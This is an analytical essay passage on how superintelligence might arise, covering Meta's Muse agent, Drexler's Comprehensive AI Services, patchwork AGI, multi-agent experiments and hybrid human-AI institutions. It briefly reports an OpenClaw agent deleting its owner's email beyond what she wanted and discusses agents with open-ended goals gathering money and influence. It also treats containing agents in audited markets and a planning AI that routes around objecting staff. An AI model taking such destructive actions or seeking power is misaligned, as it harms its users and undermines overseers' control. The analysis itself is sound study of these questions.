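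Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, carries no advertising, but Meta is exploring ways to earn money from commerce through it, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). If a maker earns a commission on the hotel its agent chooses, it has a conflict of interest that the user would struggle to detect. The political scientist Dave Karpf sees a wider conflict, arguing in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* (2025) that Meta's advantage over its rivals is its data about people's behaviour, and that the company has a long record of using such data to keep people clicking.

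Zuckerberg answers that people will not adopt agents that work against them, so once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, the industry will have solved alignment with individuals. Meta's history counts against this inference. Its apps have 3.5 billion users, yet in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states about child protection and social media addiction (The Irish Times, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’*, 2026). People often use a service because it is convenient or because their friends do, so wide use is weak evidence that it serves their interests.

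Meta promises a free version of its AI for billions of people. Those who want more computing power will bid for it in what Zuckerberg calls a "dynamic auction mechanism", which he says will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively value most. He does not say how much the free version will include, how bidding will work, or whether Meta will limit how much one customer can buy. Muse launched with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta charges up to $200 a month for the premium version of Muse Wonder, the model it released on 12 October.

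An auction measures value by what people are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have. In the courtroom example, a large company could outbid a tenant for computing power, so its superintelligent lawyer would be better than the tenant's. The auction also weakens Zuckerberg's argument that scarce computing power will go towards inventing new things because that will be worth more than automating existing work. If an employer can save $50,000 by automating a job and an amateur inventor can afford to bid only $500, the employer gets the computing power. Drago and Laine have a similar worry about an AI worker priced at about $20,000 a year, which a company would readily pay but most individuals could not afford.

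### Who owns the agent

Like the plan in Meta's 2025 letter, Muse lets users direct the AI but gives them no other control over it. Each user has a separate virtual machine, but Meta owns both the machine and the model. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* puts Meta's capital budget for 2026 at roughly $145 billion, most of it for data centres. Zuckerberg says that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models. This spreads authority within the company but gives users no vote. Other companies can also limit what users do with Muse. Amazon blocked Muse agents from shopping on its site shortly after the launch.

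Other developers openly keep some capabilities from the general public. In September 2026, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, though OpenAI plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme. Google also restricted initial access to its Gemini 4 Argon model (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, October 2026).

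Zuckerberg considers it most dangerous for laboratories to keep powerful models for themselves. But he also wants laboratories to give governments partly trained versions of new models, so that officials can fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets access. He accepts that the government might need "some period of advantage". He and OpenAI agree that some defenders should get access first, but they disagree about how long everyone else should wait and who should decide when the wait ends.

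Supporters of distribution have three replies to the charge that one company would own everybody's assistant. The most direct is to publish the weights, so that owners can alter a model and its developer cannot withdraw it. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer on 10 August and promised the weights of a stronger one, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. But a company decides separately for each model whether to publish the weights. *Life After Llama* recounts that Meta moved away from its open Llama models in April, when it released the first Muse Spark without weights and limited programmers' access to a preview for selected partners. Muse Wonder is also closed. If open models lag well behind closed ones, owners will have secure control over a weaker assistant.

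The second reply is competition between providers, and Zuckerberg wants several leading laboratories whose models have different values. Muse already has rivals, including OpenAI's Dots and an agent from Instinct, a 14-person startup that raised $1 billion in September. A user who distrusts one company can switch to another, at least until their agent has built up years of knowledge about them that they cannot take along. Competition can also make a company less careful. Three people with knowledge of the meeting say Zuckerberg decided to release Muse despite known safety problems because he feared losing ground to Instinct. Meta disputes this and says it had delayed the launch for months to get safety right.

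The third reply is to run the AI on the user's own machine, which gives the user the most control but also costs them the most. Even Muse Glimmer, which Meta intends for local use, needs more memory than typical consumer machines have, according to The Irish Times (2026). Data centres are also cheaper per request because they pool the work of many users. Drago and Laine suggest a compromise in which people rent machines and can verify that the operator cannot look inside them.

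OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can download and modify, gives some idea of what local control is like. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent running on a Mac mini began deleting the email of its owner, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She could stop the agent without asking a company because she owned the machine and could reach it, but no company was monitoring the agent for faults.

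## The case that general capability arises from many cooperating AI systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) described a future in which superhuman ability belongs to a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job for a client. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Drexler questioned the assumption, common to the cases for a single winner and for personal agents, that a capable AI is one complete system. Those two cases differ over how many people should have one.

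### Services that build services

A system can have extensive knowledge of the world without having any plans for it. One of Drexler's examples is a translation service, which takes in a text, translates it, and is then finished. More knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would improve its translations, but would not give it any task beyond the text it had received.

A collection of such services could still be general, because some services can develop new ones. Suppose a client wants a system that finds cracks in bridges from drone footage, and none exists. One service interprets the request and asks the client questions. Others propose designs, train candidate systems and test them. After release, others monitor the crack-finder and collect complaints for the next version. The crack-finder is fixed software, and the services that built it did not have to modify themselves either.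 If the collection can do this for any task, Drexler counts it as generally intelligent, even if no single part of it is.

Recursive self-improvement works the same way in Drexler's model. AI research consists of many loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. None of them requires an AI that can do everything. As AI takes over more of these jobs, progress in each speeds up the others. This creates the feedback loop Good described, but it improves the research field as a whole and doesn't require a machine that redesigns itself. Drexler saw no obvious limit to the pace, so someone who accepts his model can still expect an intelligence explosion.

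He also thought the model would ease the conflict between speed and oversight. A better training algorithm has no effect on the world until somebody builds it into a product, so basic research could run quickly while people concentrated on checking the products. This works only if the research systems cannot act outside the laboratory's computers, which is harder to guarantee once they run code and use the internet.

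Drexler saw little reason to build a self-improving agent instead, because services could supply the same things customers would want from it, such as a spacecraft design or a treatment plan. Any technology good enough to build such an agent could first speed up ordinary development. Developers also find separate parts easier to test, replace and reuse than one sealed system.

### Why a set of services need not be one agent

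Drexler thought the case for treating a whole system of AI services as one big agent with one goal was extraordinarily weak. Many people who worried about AI had assumed that a system of rational agents would amount to such an agent. Discussions of rational agents usually start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. This function gives every possible outcome a score.

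A service that acts only once cannot make inconsistent choices, so it automatically satisfies the theorem's conditions, and its utility function need not extend beyond its task. Making the service more intelligent does not change this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and Drexler pointed out that this includes small goals that end when the task does.

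A system made of consistent agents also need not be consistent as a whole. There is no standard way to merge several utility functions into one, and agents who each choose rationally can reach an outcome that all of them like less than another available one. A client can even use conflict between agents to get checks and alternatives that a single agent can't offer. One service can propose a bridge design, another can look for faults in it, and the client can go to a competitor if neither is any good.

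These arguments show only that a system of services can avoid becoming one agent, not that it will. Drexler conceded that people could assemble services into an agent, that evolutionary pressures might produce unintended agent-like behaviour, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. He thought people would probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevented it. He hoped that superhuman services would come first, so that defenders could use them to design and install security systems before a dangerous agent appeared. An agent that could have dominated an unprepared world would then face opponents of similar ability.

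### One model in many roles

Drexler had expected specialised systems to supply specialised services, but by 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he acknowledged that one general technology, the large language model, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still thought the services model described the industry well, because developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training or instructions in the prompt. He thought the adapted versions could do those jobs better, more cheaply and more reliably.

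But he now thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his 2019 argument that building broad ability into a single system would be more complex than spreading it over many. General agents looked easier to build than he had supposed, and he expected people to build them even though services made them less valuable. He was also not reassured by the models' ability to imitate people, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate an ambitious schemer, regardless of what rational choice theory requires.

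### General ability as a patchwork

A more recent version of the idea is based on language-model agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that are not general individually. Current models have uneven abilities. The same model can reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and make an embarrassing mistake on an easier one. If agents have different gaps, a network can cover them by sending each task to the agent that handles it best.

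Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a report on a company's finances. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work and assigns Agent B, which can search, to find market news and the company's official filings. Agent C specialises in reading documents and extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D can run code, so it works out the trends from those figures and the market news. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. In their account, the four agents together can do financial analysis that none of them could do alone.

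These agents differ mainly in their tools, though. A developer could give one agent the search engine, the document reader and the ability to run code, and it might write the whole report. The hypothesis depends on differences that are harder to remove. Tomašev and colleagues identify one in scaffolding, the software around a model that breaks down its work and gives it instructions. Scaffolding that makes an agent better at tax law may make it worse at everything else, so agents built for different markets diverge even if they share a model.

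Price is the other reason Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. A firm that sorts invoices, for example, has no reason to pay for a system that can prove theorems. The researchers therefore expect demand for many cheap, specialised agents and for routers that direct work among them. The resulting AGI would be more like a mature economy than a product, and people would mostly orchestrate the work and verify the results.

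Such an economy needs common rules for communication. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024, gives AI systems a standard way to connect to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different developers find each other and pass on tasks. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may contribute as much to general ability as better agents do. The network will stay sparse if connecting an agent remains expensive, but it could grow more complex very quickly if connecting becomes almost free.

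A patchwork of AI systems might become general without anyone noticing. No developer would have a finished system to test, and a new orchestrator could suddenly make existing agents much more capable as a group. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They also suggest confining agents to audited markets cut off from the open internet, because agents that are harmless separately may do harm together.

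### Markets and central planners

Genewein and colleagues extend the idea from AGI to superintelligence. In their version, each member of the group is already an AGI, and the group outperforms any one member the way a research institute outperforms a single scientist. They describe two ways to organise the group. In a market, agents buy and sell work, and prices and auctions direct effort to where it is most valuable, with no central planner. In a centrally steered collective, one planner gathers information and gives orders.

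Central planning is difficult in large human organisations because people communicate slowly, so information has to pass through many layers of managers. AI agents can exchange far more information and may all be copies of one system with the same aims. An AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues ask which situations favour each form of organisation, and do not expect one to win everywhere. The answer matters for Hayek's argument about local knowledge, because a planner with fast enough communication depends less on prices to learn what its agents know.

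Genewein and colleagues trace the collective intelligence of human organisations to parallel work and specialisation. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Specialisation can also build on itself, because the resources it saves can support more members and even narrower specialists. Today's AI groups mostly lack specialisation. Their "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions, and their gains often come from working in parallel. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether a group of near-identical models can gain much beyond that.

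### What happens when agents work in teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents. They tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. One model was left out of two task sets because it was no longer available. One arrangement used a single agent. In the other four, agents worked separately and had their answers joined by a program, reported to an orchestrator, debated with each other, or reported to an orchestrator with some direct discussion among themselves. All five arrangements had the same tools and prompts, and each team used roughly as much computation in total as the single agent.

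| Task | Average results of the teams, relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57 to 81 per cent better |
| Finding information across websites | From 35 per cent worse to 9 per cent better |
| Common office tasks | From 11 per cent worse to 6 per cent better |
| Command-line computing tasks | 19 per cent worse with an orchestrator, 2 per cent better working separately |
| Fixing faults in software | 2 to 15 per cent worse |
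| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 39 to 70 per cent worse |

Teams helped most in financial analysis, the job in Tomašev and colleagues' example. With an orchestrator, the average score rose from 0.349 to 0.631. A single agent ran its searches one after another and did not get far with any of them, while a team could look into several sources at once.

Teams did badly on the Minecraft tasks because each step depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the diorite on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary. The team had no more computation than the single agent, so messages between its agents left less computation for making the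 wall.

Teams can also pass on mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that agents working separately amplify errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when an orchestrator checks the results. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also propose the rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of the tasks. If so, adding agents would help less as models improve, which would weaken the case for the patchwork hypothesis. But the evidence for the exact figure is weak. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the statistical relationship behind it did not hold up once Kim and colleagues corrected for many of their results being related.

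Yang and Shi tested the rule in customer service, where an agent has to talk to someone, follow company policy and change records correctly. They ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent that handled everything with a team of three copies of the same model: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent and a policy adviser. The team members shared a limit on how much text they could generate, based on the single agent's normal use.

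The team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12 to 44 points lower. It did worse in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business and tied in the other. In two combinations where the 45 per cent rule predicted a benefit, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the limit for those two, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure a model's output). The team also did not make noticeably fewer wrongful changes to the records, although reducing them was the main reason to have an adviser.

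The design put the team at a disadvantage. Its orchestrator could not see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's instructions exactly as written. Yang and Shi had built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. They also tested small and mid-sized models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. The result also depended on which model played the customer. Using a different one turned the single tie into a 10-point gain for the team. The experiment is better evidence that a plausible team can fail badly than that teams generally do.

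Other comparisons that take cost into account point in the same direction. Yang and Shi describe an experiment by Tran and Kiela, who gave single agents and teams the same budget. A single agent was best or tied for best at every budget except the smallest. Jwalapuram and colleagues did not equalise the budgets, and found that automatically designed teams mostly did worse than asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer, although the teams cost up to ten times as much. But Kang and colleagues made an agent more reliable at the airline tasks by adding specialised programs that checked its actions against its conversation with the customer. That fits Drexler's idea of services that criticise each other better than it fits the idea that more agents are generally better.

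A single agent can also imitate a team by looking up the relevant instructions in a library of skills and following them, instead of handing work to specialists. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that this can approximate a team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. Once the library grows past a certain size, the agent begins to choose the wrong skill, especially when several are easily confused. Sorting the skills into a hierarchy reduces these errors. So a single agent with enough skills also needs a router, though the router can be part of the agent.

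A single model may be able to get some of the benefit of debate. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) finds that models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, produce more questions, changes of perspective and internal disagreement than ordinary language models do. This provides some of a team's diversity without passing messages between agents.

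None of these experiments directly tests the patchwork hypothesis, which concerns vast numbers of agents with different training, tools and private data. The experiments use a handful of agents, usually copies of one model, on tasks that one agent can at least attempt. An airline's agent can change a booking because the airline gives it access to booking records, and greater intelligence alone would not give another agent that access. Such differences could keep a network useful however good single models become, but they reflect permission more than ability.

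### General models against specialists

The price argument has weakened for the same reason that Drexler's did. A buyer who wants something cheaper than the best model can use last year's general model instead of a specialist. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, or even 13-fold. If prices fall tenfold a year, a general model that costs 20 times as much as a specialist will reach the specialist's present price in about 16 months. Specialists get cheaper too, and Tomašev and colleagues expect them to remain slightly cheaper than general models. That saving is worthwhile for a company that processes millions of documents, but it may be too small to justify choosing and supervising a hundred agents at a small firm with a hundred different tasks.

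Tomašev and colleagues also relied on models' inability to complete long tasks, noting in late 2025 that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. METR, which measures these horizons, defines them by how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers its current set of tasks unreliable for measuring horizons beyond 16 hours.

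The longer horizons come mostly from software work, so they do not show that any one model is general, and a model can still be weak elsewhere. They also make better networks possible, because an orchestrator has to keep track of a project from start to finish. But the hypothesis is that AGI will appear in a network before any single agent has it, so every improvement in single agents shortens the period in which that could happen.

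### Whether tools stay tools

The writer Gwern Branwen challenged the idea of AI as a set of tools before Drexler's report. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), he argued that an AI that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read it and act, so a competitor that lets its AI act directly will be faster and cheaper. He thought acting would also make AI more intelligent, because a system that chooses what data to gather, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more than one that takes whatever people supply. He therefore expected competition to turn tools into agents even if everybody preferred tools.

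Drexler accepted part of this. He expected people to hand tactical control to AI in markets and on battlefields, where speed matters. He thought the pressure to do so was weak for strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people can judge the advice before following it. Separate development services could choose the data and experiments for learning, so the product would not have to. He also argued that optimising a system for a limited task makes it more focused, leaving its components no spare time for unrelated aims such as world domination.

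Events since then support Gwern's view on acting. Muse books travel and sends emails because its users want the job done, and OpenClaw can delete a mailbox. It is less clear that such agents are acquiring open-ended goals, which is what Drexler most wanted to avoid. An agent booking a flight is finished once it has the ticket, but one told to run a shop at a profit has no such end point and would have reasons to gather money, information and influence. Drexler's defence therefore gets weaker as people give AI longer and vaguer jobs, even if each agent does exactly what its owner asked.

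The objection is weaker against the patchwork hypothesis, which already assumes agents. The danger there is that the orchestrator becomes the single agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. If one program sets the goals, divides the work and decides which results to accept, the specialists are in effect its tools, however many there are.

### Many agents, one owner

A network of cooperating agents can belong to one company. Only its capability is then distributed, because the company builds the agents and decides what they do. The same is true of thousands of copies of a model run by one operator. A rival or government dealing with the company gains nothing from its AI having many parts.

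Drexler wrote that the way AI divides up research tasks is only loosely connected to the way organisations divide up the industry. His model works with many independent research groups, but he also saw that if progress became very fast and depended on tools that their owners kept private, wide gaps could open between competitors and the leader could end up with most of the capability. A single winning project could therefore be a network of services with no self-improving machine at its centre. Drexler's argument does little to show that no project will win.

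He suggested that policy might divide complementary capabilities among organisations, so that each depended on the others and could see what they were doing. A market of agents with many owners might achieve something similar without a plan, but only if the owners don't depend on the same suppliers. The four agents that write the financial report could belong to four companies but run on the same laboratory's model, in which case all four would stop working if the laboratory withdrew it.

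## The case that people, institutions and AI form one hybrid system

In the patchwork hypothesis, AI agents do most of the work, while people mainly give orders and check results. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, give people a larger role. They call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They expect the next jump in intelligence to come from mixed societies of people and AI, because they think every earlier jump came from a new kind of social unit.

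Evans and colleagues begin their history with primates, whose intelligence grew with the size of their groups rather than the difficulty of their habitats. Language then let people build on what earlier generations had learned, which the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet". Writing, law and bureaucracy moved some of this shared intelligence into institutions that can plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the whole economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

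They see large language models as the next step, because these models learn from the written record of everything that came before. They imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents in a society whose intelligence grows the way a city does. They call a combination of people and AI that acts as a unit a "centaur", and expect each person to join and leave several a day. The law already treats a company or a state as a single actor, although no member fully controls it.

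The argument is most convincing for work that already depends on many institutions, where AI supplies one part of an existing system. A drug designed by an AI, for example, still needs patients for its trials, a regulator to approve it and doctors to prescribe it.

### Whether the pattern supports a forecast

The history is weaker evidence than it first appears. Evans and colleagues write that no earlier jump in intelligence was an upgrade to individual hardware, but the primate jump seems to have been both social and individual. The claim about primates rests on the work of the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who found that species with larger groups also have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. If group life made primates more intelligent, it did so partly by giving each animal a better brain.

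They also borrow the biological idea of a major evolutionary transition, such as the one from single cells to animals. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the biologist Paul Rainey points out that some transitions only change how living things store and pass on information, while others also create a new individual on which natural selection acts. Writing, for example, changed how people store information, but it is much less clear that it turned a city into such an individual.

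Biologists who think human societies are becoming individuals disagree about which ones and when. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Andersson and Czárán argue that the new individual is a closed group of people together with its culture, and that it emerged more than 500,000 and possibly two million years ago. Carmel speculates that whole societies are only gradually becoming crude organisms. Shi (2026) adds in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that even if people and AI merged into an evolutionary individual, they would need further organisation to count as a single mind. A society can become more capable without becoming either an individual or a single mind. But an animal's cells cooperate largely because they survive or die together, and the people and AI systems in a company lack that reason to cooperate.

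A bigger problem for the forecast is that nobody could copy or speed up the members of earlier societies. A temple that wanted twice as many scribes had to spend years training them, and no scribe could learn to think ten times faster. Connecting more people and organising them better was almost the only way to get much more intelligence quickly, so the jumps since then were, unsurprisingly, social. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives a related reason for caution about comparing human groups with AI. A person's software can't be separated from their hardware, so a fence can stop a person from spreading but is unlikely to stop a program.

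Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year for another decade, developers could run more copies of each AI system running today than there are people on Earth. A society that can add members by copying AI systems may not need its existing members.

The historical pattern is therefore better evidence that the next jump will involve many minds than that it will involve people. A society made up only of AI agents would fit the pattern just as well. Evans and colleagues write that humans "remain in the loop", but the pattern is no reason to expect that a society that could manage without people would keep them there.

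### The global brain

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, offers a reason why an artificial mind might need society. Since the 1990s he has argued that people, computers and the connections between them are forming a "global brain". In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, his history of the idea, he writes that no person, organisation or machine controls this system, because its knowledge and intelligence are spread over all its parts. By contrast, the cases for a single winner and for personal agents both rest on the assumption that somebody directs the AI, though they differ on who.

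Heylighen applied this view to the intelligence explosion in a 2012 paper, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*. He argued that intelligence depends on constant, detailed interaction with the world, in which a mind acts, sees what happens and corrects itself. A program that redesigned itself inside a closed computer would lack this feedback. It could get better at its own tests without finding out whether those tests matched anything in the outside world. Heylighen concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies.

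In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Heylighen argues that language models learn from human writing what people find relevant as well as what they know, and that this lets them avoid what he calls the frame problem. Someone buying a kettle could consider its price, safety, looks, reliability, effect on the environment and endless other things. These considerations interact, so the number of combinations soon exceeds what any computer could work through. Animals avoid the problem because natural selection has given them shortcuts, such as spitting out a bitter berry without reasoning about poison.

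He therefore thinks that the orthogonality thesis, which says that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, does not apply to language models. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, and which had learned no human values, would get lost in the possibilities before it became dangerous. Language models also have no needs of their own and take their goals from their users. On this account, people supply the purpose and much of the judgement about what matters, while the model supplies more knowledge than any person has.

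Heylighen's argument shows that an AI needs a society to learn from, but not that it needs one to work with. A trained model keeps what it has learned from people even if they stop contributing. Developers also don't plan to isolate their systems. Muse already deals with sellers and websites, and a laboratory could get plenty of correction from customers, experiments and robots. The argument is strong when applied to a machine that gains power by thinking in isolation, but much weaker when applied to a company whose AI works throughout the economy.

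### Whether companies are already superintelligent

Glen Weyl, who co-wrote *Plurality*, thinks superintelligence is thousands of years old. In a talk described in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have capabilities that individuals lack. His claim is true if superintelligence only has to outdo one person, but that standard is easy to meet.

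Weyl gives the example of Kaizen, a system that Japanese industry adopted after the Second World War. It gave factory workers carefully chosen information about the rest of the production process, which made them better at improving their own step. Factories became more capable by connecting their existing workers better, without hiring cleverer ones. He argues that AI needs a similar connection to people. In his view, an AI system cut off from people is dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable, and less useful because it has no place in how people produce things.

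Thomas Malone, who founded MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, takes a similar view in his 2018 book *Superminds*. He defines a supermind as a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent, a category that includes hierarchies, markets, democracies and communities. Computers can join such a group as tools, assistants, peers or managers. The definition covers nearly every functioning organisation, so calling a company a supermind does not indicate how intelligent it is.

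AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that companies are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They far outperform individuals on work that people can divide into many human-sized pieces, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of places at once. AI Impacts similarly points out that a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one member of its staff.

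Companies cannot become arbitrarily fast by hiring, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. AISafety.info also doubts that a crowd of ordinary thinkers can match an exceptional one, and guesses that ten thousand average physicists would have failed to invent general relativity. A 1999 chess game put this to the test. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, played against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to discuss and vote on each move. Kasparov won, but he found the game exceptionally hard. With good advisers and a forum for discussion, the crowd had played far better than its average member could. One reader of AISafety.info's article thinks that clever enough organisation could give a group of human-level minds superhuman quality of thought, or even superhuman speed.

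Companies also resemble the AI in darker scenarios because they pursue aims that their members may not share. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this comparison in an essay on runaway capitalism. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander disliked the essay but accepted the resemblance, since both might pursue one goal relentlessly and ignore most of what people value. But he also described evolution as the same general kind of optimiser, and evolution does not think. The resemblance is therefore a reason to worry about what companies aim for, but we can infer little from it about how intelligent they are.

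AI could remove some of the limits on companies. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. A commenter in *What is the relevance of profit per employee* bets that organisations would work much better if they could brainwash their employees, and a company staffed by copies of one obedient model would come close to that. But these gains in speed and unity come from the AI, so the more a company relies on them, the more its human staff become the main source of delay and disagreement.

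### One benefits agency in four arrangements

Evans and colleagues expect centaurs to take many forms, from one person with many agents to shifting groups of people and AI. They also call allocating benefits a high-stakes use of AI. For example, a public agency might have a director, 200 caseworkers, reviewers who check their decisions, and an appeals panel. When a warehouse worker with an injured back applies for a disability benefit, the agency could combine people and AI in any of four ways, and switch between them without changing its organisation chart.

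| | One person directs many agents | One AI serves many people | An AI plans and hires people | People or AI fill fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the goal** | The caseworker, within the law | Each caseworker, within instructions from head office and the supplier | The director sets a target, and the AI sets every goal below it | The law that defines the roles |
| **Who does the work** | The agents | Caseworkers, with the AI's help | People and AI, in small pieces | Whoever fills the caseworker's role |
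| **Who checks it** | The caseworker, then a reviewer | Each caseworker, then a reviewer | Mostly the AI | Whoever fills the reviewer's role, and the panel on appeal |
| **Who can stop it** | The caseworker | Head office or the supplier, though any caseworker can ignore the AI | The director | The reviewer or panel for one claim, the legislature for all of them |

**One person directs many agents.** The caseworker sends one agent to collect the medical records and another to check the worker's earnings. A third compares what they find with the rules, and a fourth drafts a decision. She reads the draft, looks up anything she doubts, and signs. If she handles ten claims in an eight-hour day, she has 48 minutes for each. If the agency raises her load to 200, she has less than two and a half minutes and can do little except sign, so the agents decide almost every claim even though her powers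 haven't changed.

**One AI serves many people.** All 200 caseworkers use the same assistant. One of them asks it whether the warehouse worker meets the rule on walking. It reads his records and gives an answer with reasons, and she makes the decision. Suppose the supplier updates the model, and it begins to treat someone who can walk 50 metres in severe pain as simply able to walk 50 metres. Each answer looks reasonable to the caseworker who reads it, but refusals rise in every office at once. Caseworkers working on their own would have made a variety of mistakes, some of them in claimants' favour. Somebody has to look at figures for the whole agency to notice this one. Although the supplier is not on the agency's organisation chart, it has in effect changed the agency's policy.

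**An AI plans and hires people.** The director tells a planning system to clear 40,000 waiting claims by December without exceeding the budget. The system works out what information each claim needs and breaks the job into tasks. It pays one person to ask the warehouse worker five questions by phone, another to photograph the stairs to his flat, and a doctor to read a scan. It has a second doctor check the first one's reading, then combines the answers and issues a decision. The caseworkers keep their jobs and titles, but they now take tasks from the system and are, in Licklider's words, "there more to help than to be helped". None of them sees a whole claim, and if one objects to a task, the system gives it to somebody else.

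Dividing the work this way can be effective. *The Dance of Super-Human Intelligences* (Brockwell and Pescetelli, 2025) describes a 2011 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which about 9,000 teams tried to reconstruct shredded documents. The winners used software to suggest which pieces fitted together and people to confirm the matches. But those people knew the goal and could see whether a page made sense. In the agency, only the planning system has access to the whole claim, and its target may leave out something important, such as the claimants who cannot use a phone.

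**People or AI fill fixed roles.** Evans and colleagues put most of their hope in this arrangement. They compare it to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. In the agency, a caseworker must give reasons, a reviewer can send the decision back, and the appeals panel can overturn it. The agency might first give the caseworker's role to an AI and have human reviewers catch its mistakes. Later, to save money, it might automate the reviewers and then the panel. If all three run on the same model, the misreading of the walking rule could pass every check even though everyone follows the procedure. Evans and colleagues would want the AI systems that check one another to have distinct values.

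The comparison with a courtroom also has a weakness, because it matters who sits on a jury. Courts choose jurors from the public so that a defendant is judged by other citizens who live under the same laws. Twelve copies of a model might follow the procedure correctly and still be no substitute for those citizens. It may also matter who fills some of the agency's roles. A claimant may accept a refusal from an official who can be questioned in public and dismissed, but not the same refusal from a program.

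### What would count against the hybrid view

Some versions of the hybrid view are so broad that no evidence could contradict them. Evans and colleagues describe even the private reasoning of one model as a society, because it resembles a debate, and they see every language model as a product of human social life. By that standard, a single machine that ran the world from one data centre would still be social and partly human. The view can be tested only if a hybrid has to include living people whose present work improves the result.

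Removing the people would test whether the agency works as a hybrid system. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) quotes Tsvetkova and colleagues' warning that nobody can work out how a mixed network will behave from its people or machines alone, so the test has to compare whole systems. The agency could process the same thousand claims twice, first with its usual mix of people and AI and then with AI in every role, using the same records and powers each time. Independent experts would then judge the decisions without knowing which system made them. The presence of staff is not enough to show that the system is hybrid, because the caseworker with 200 claims a day may have little influence on the decisions.

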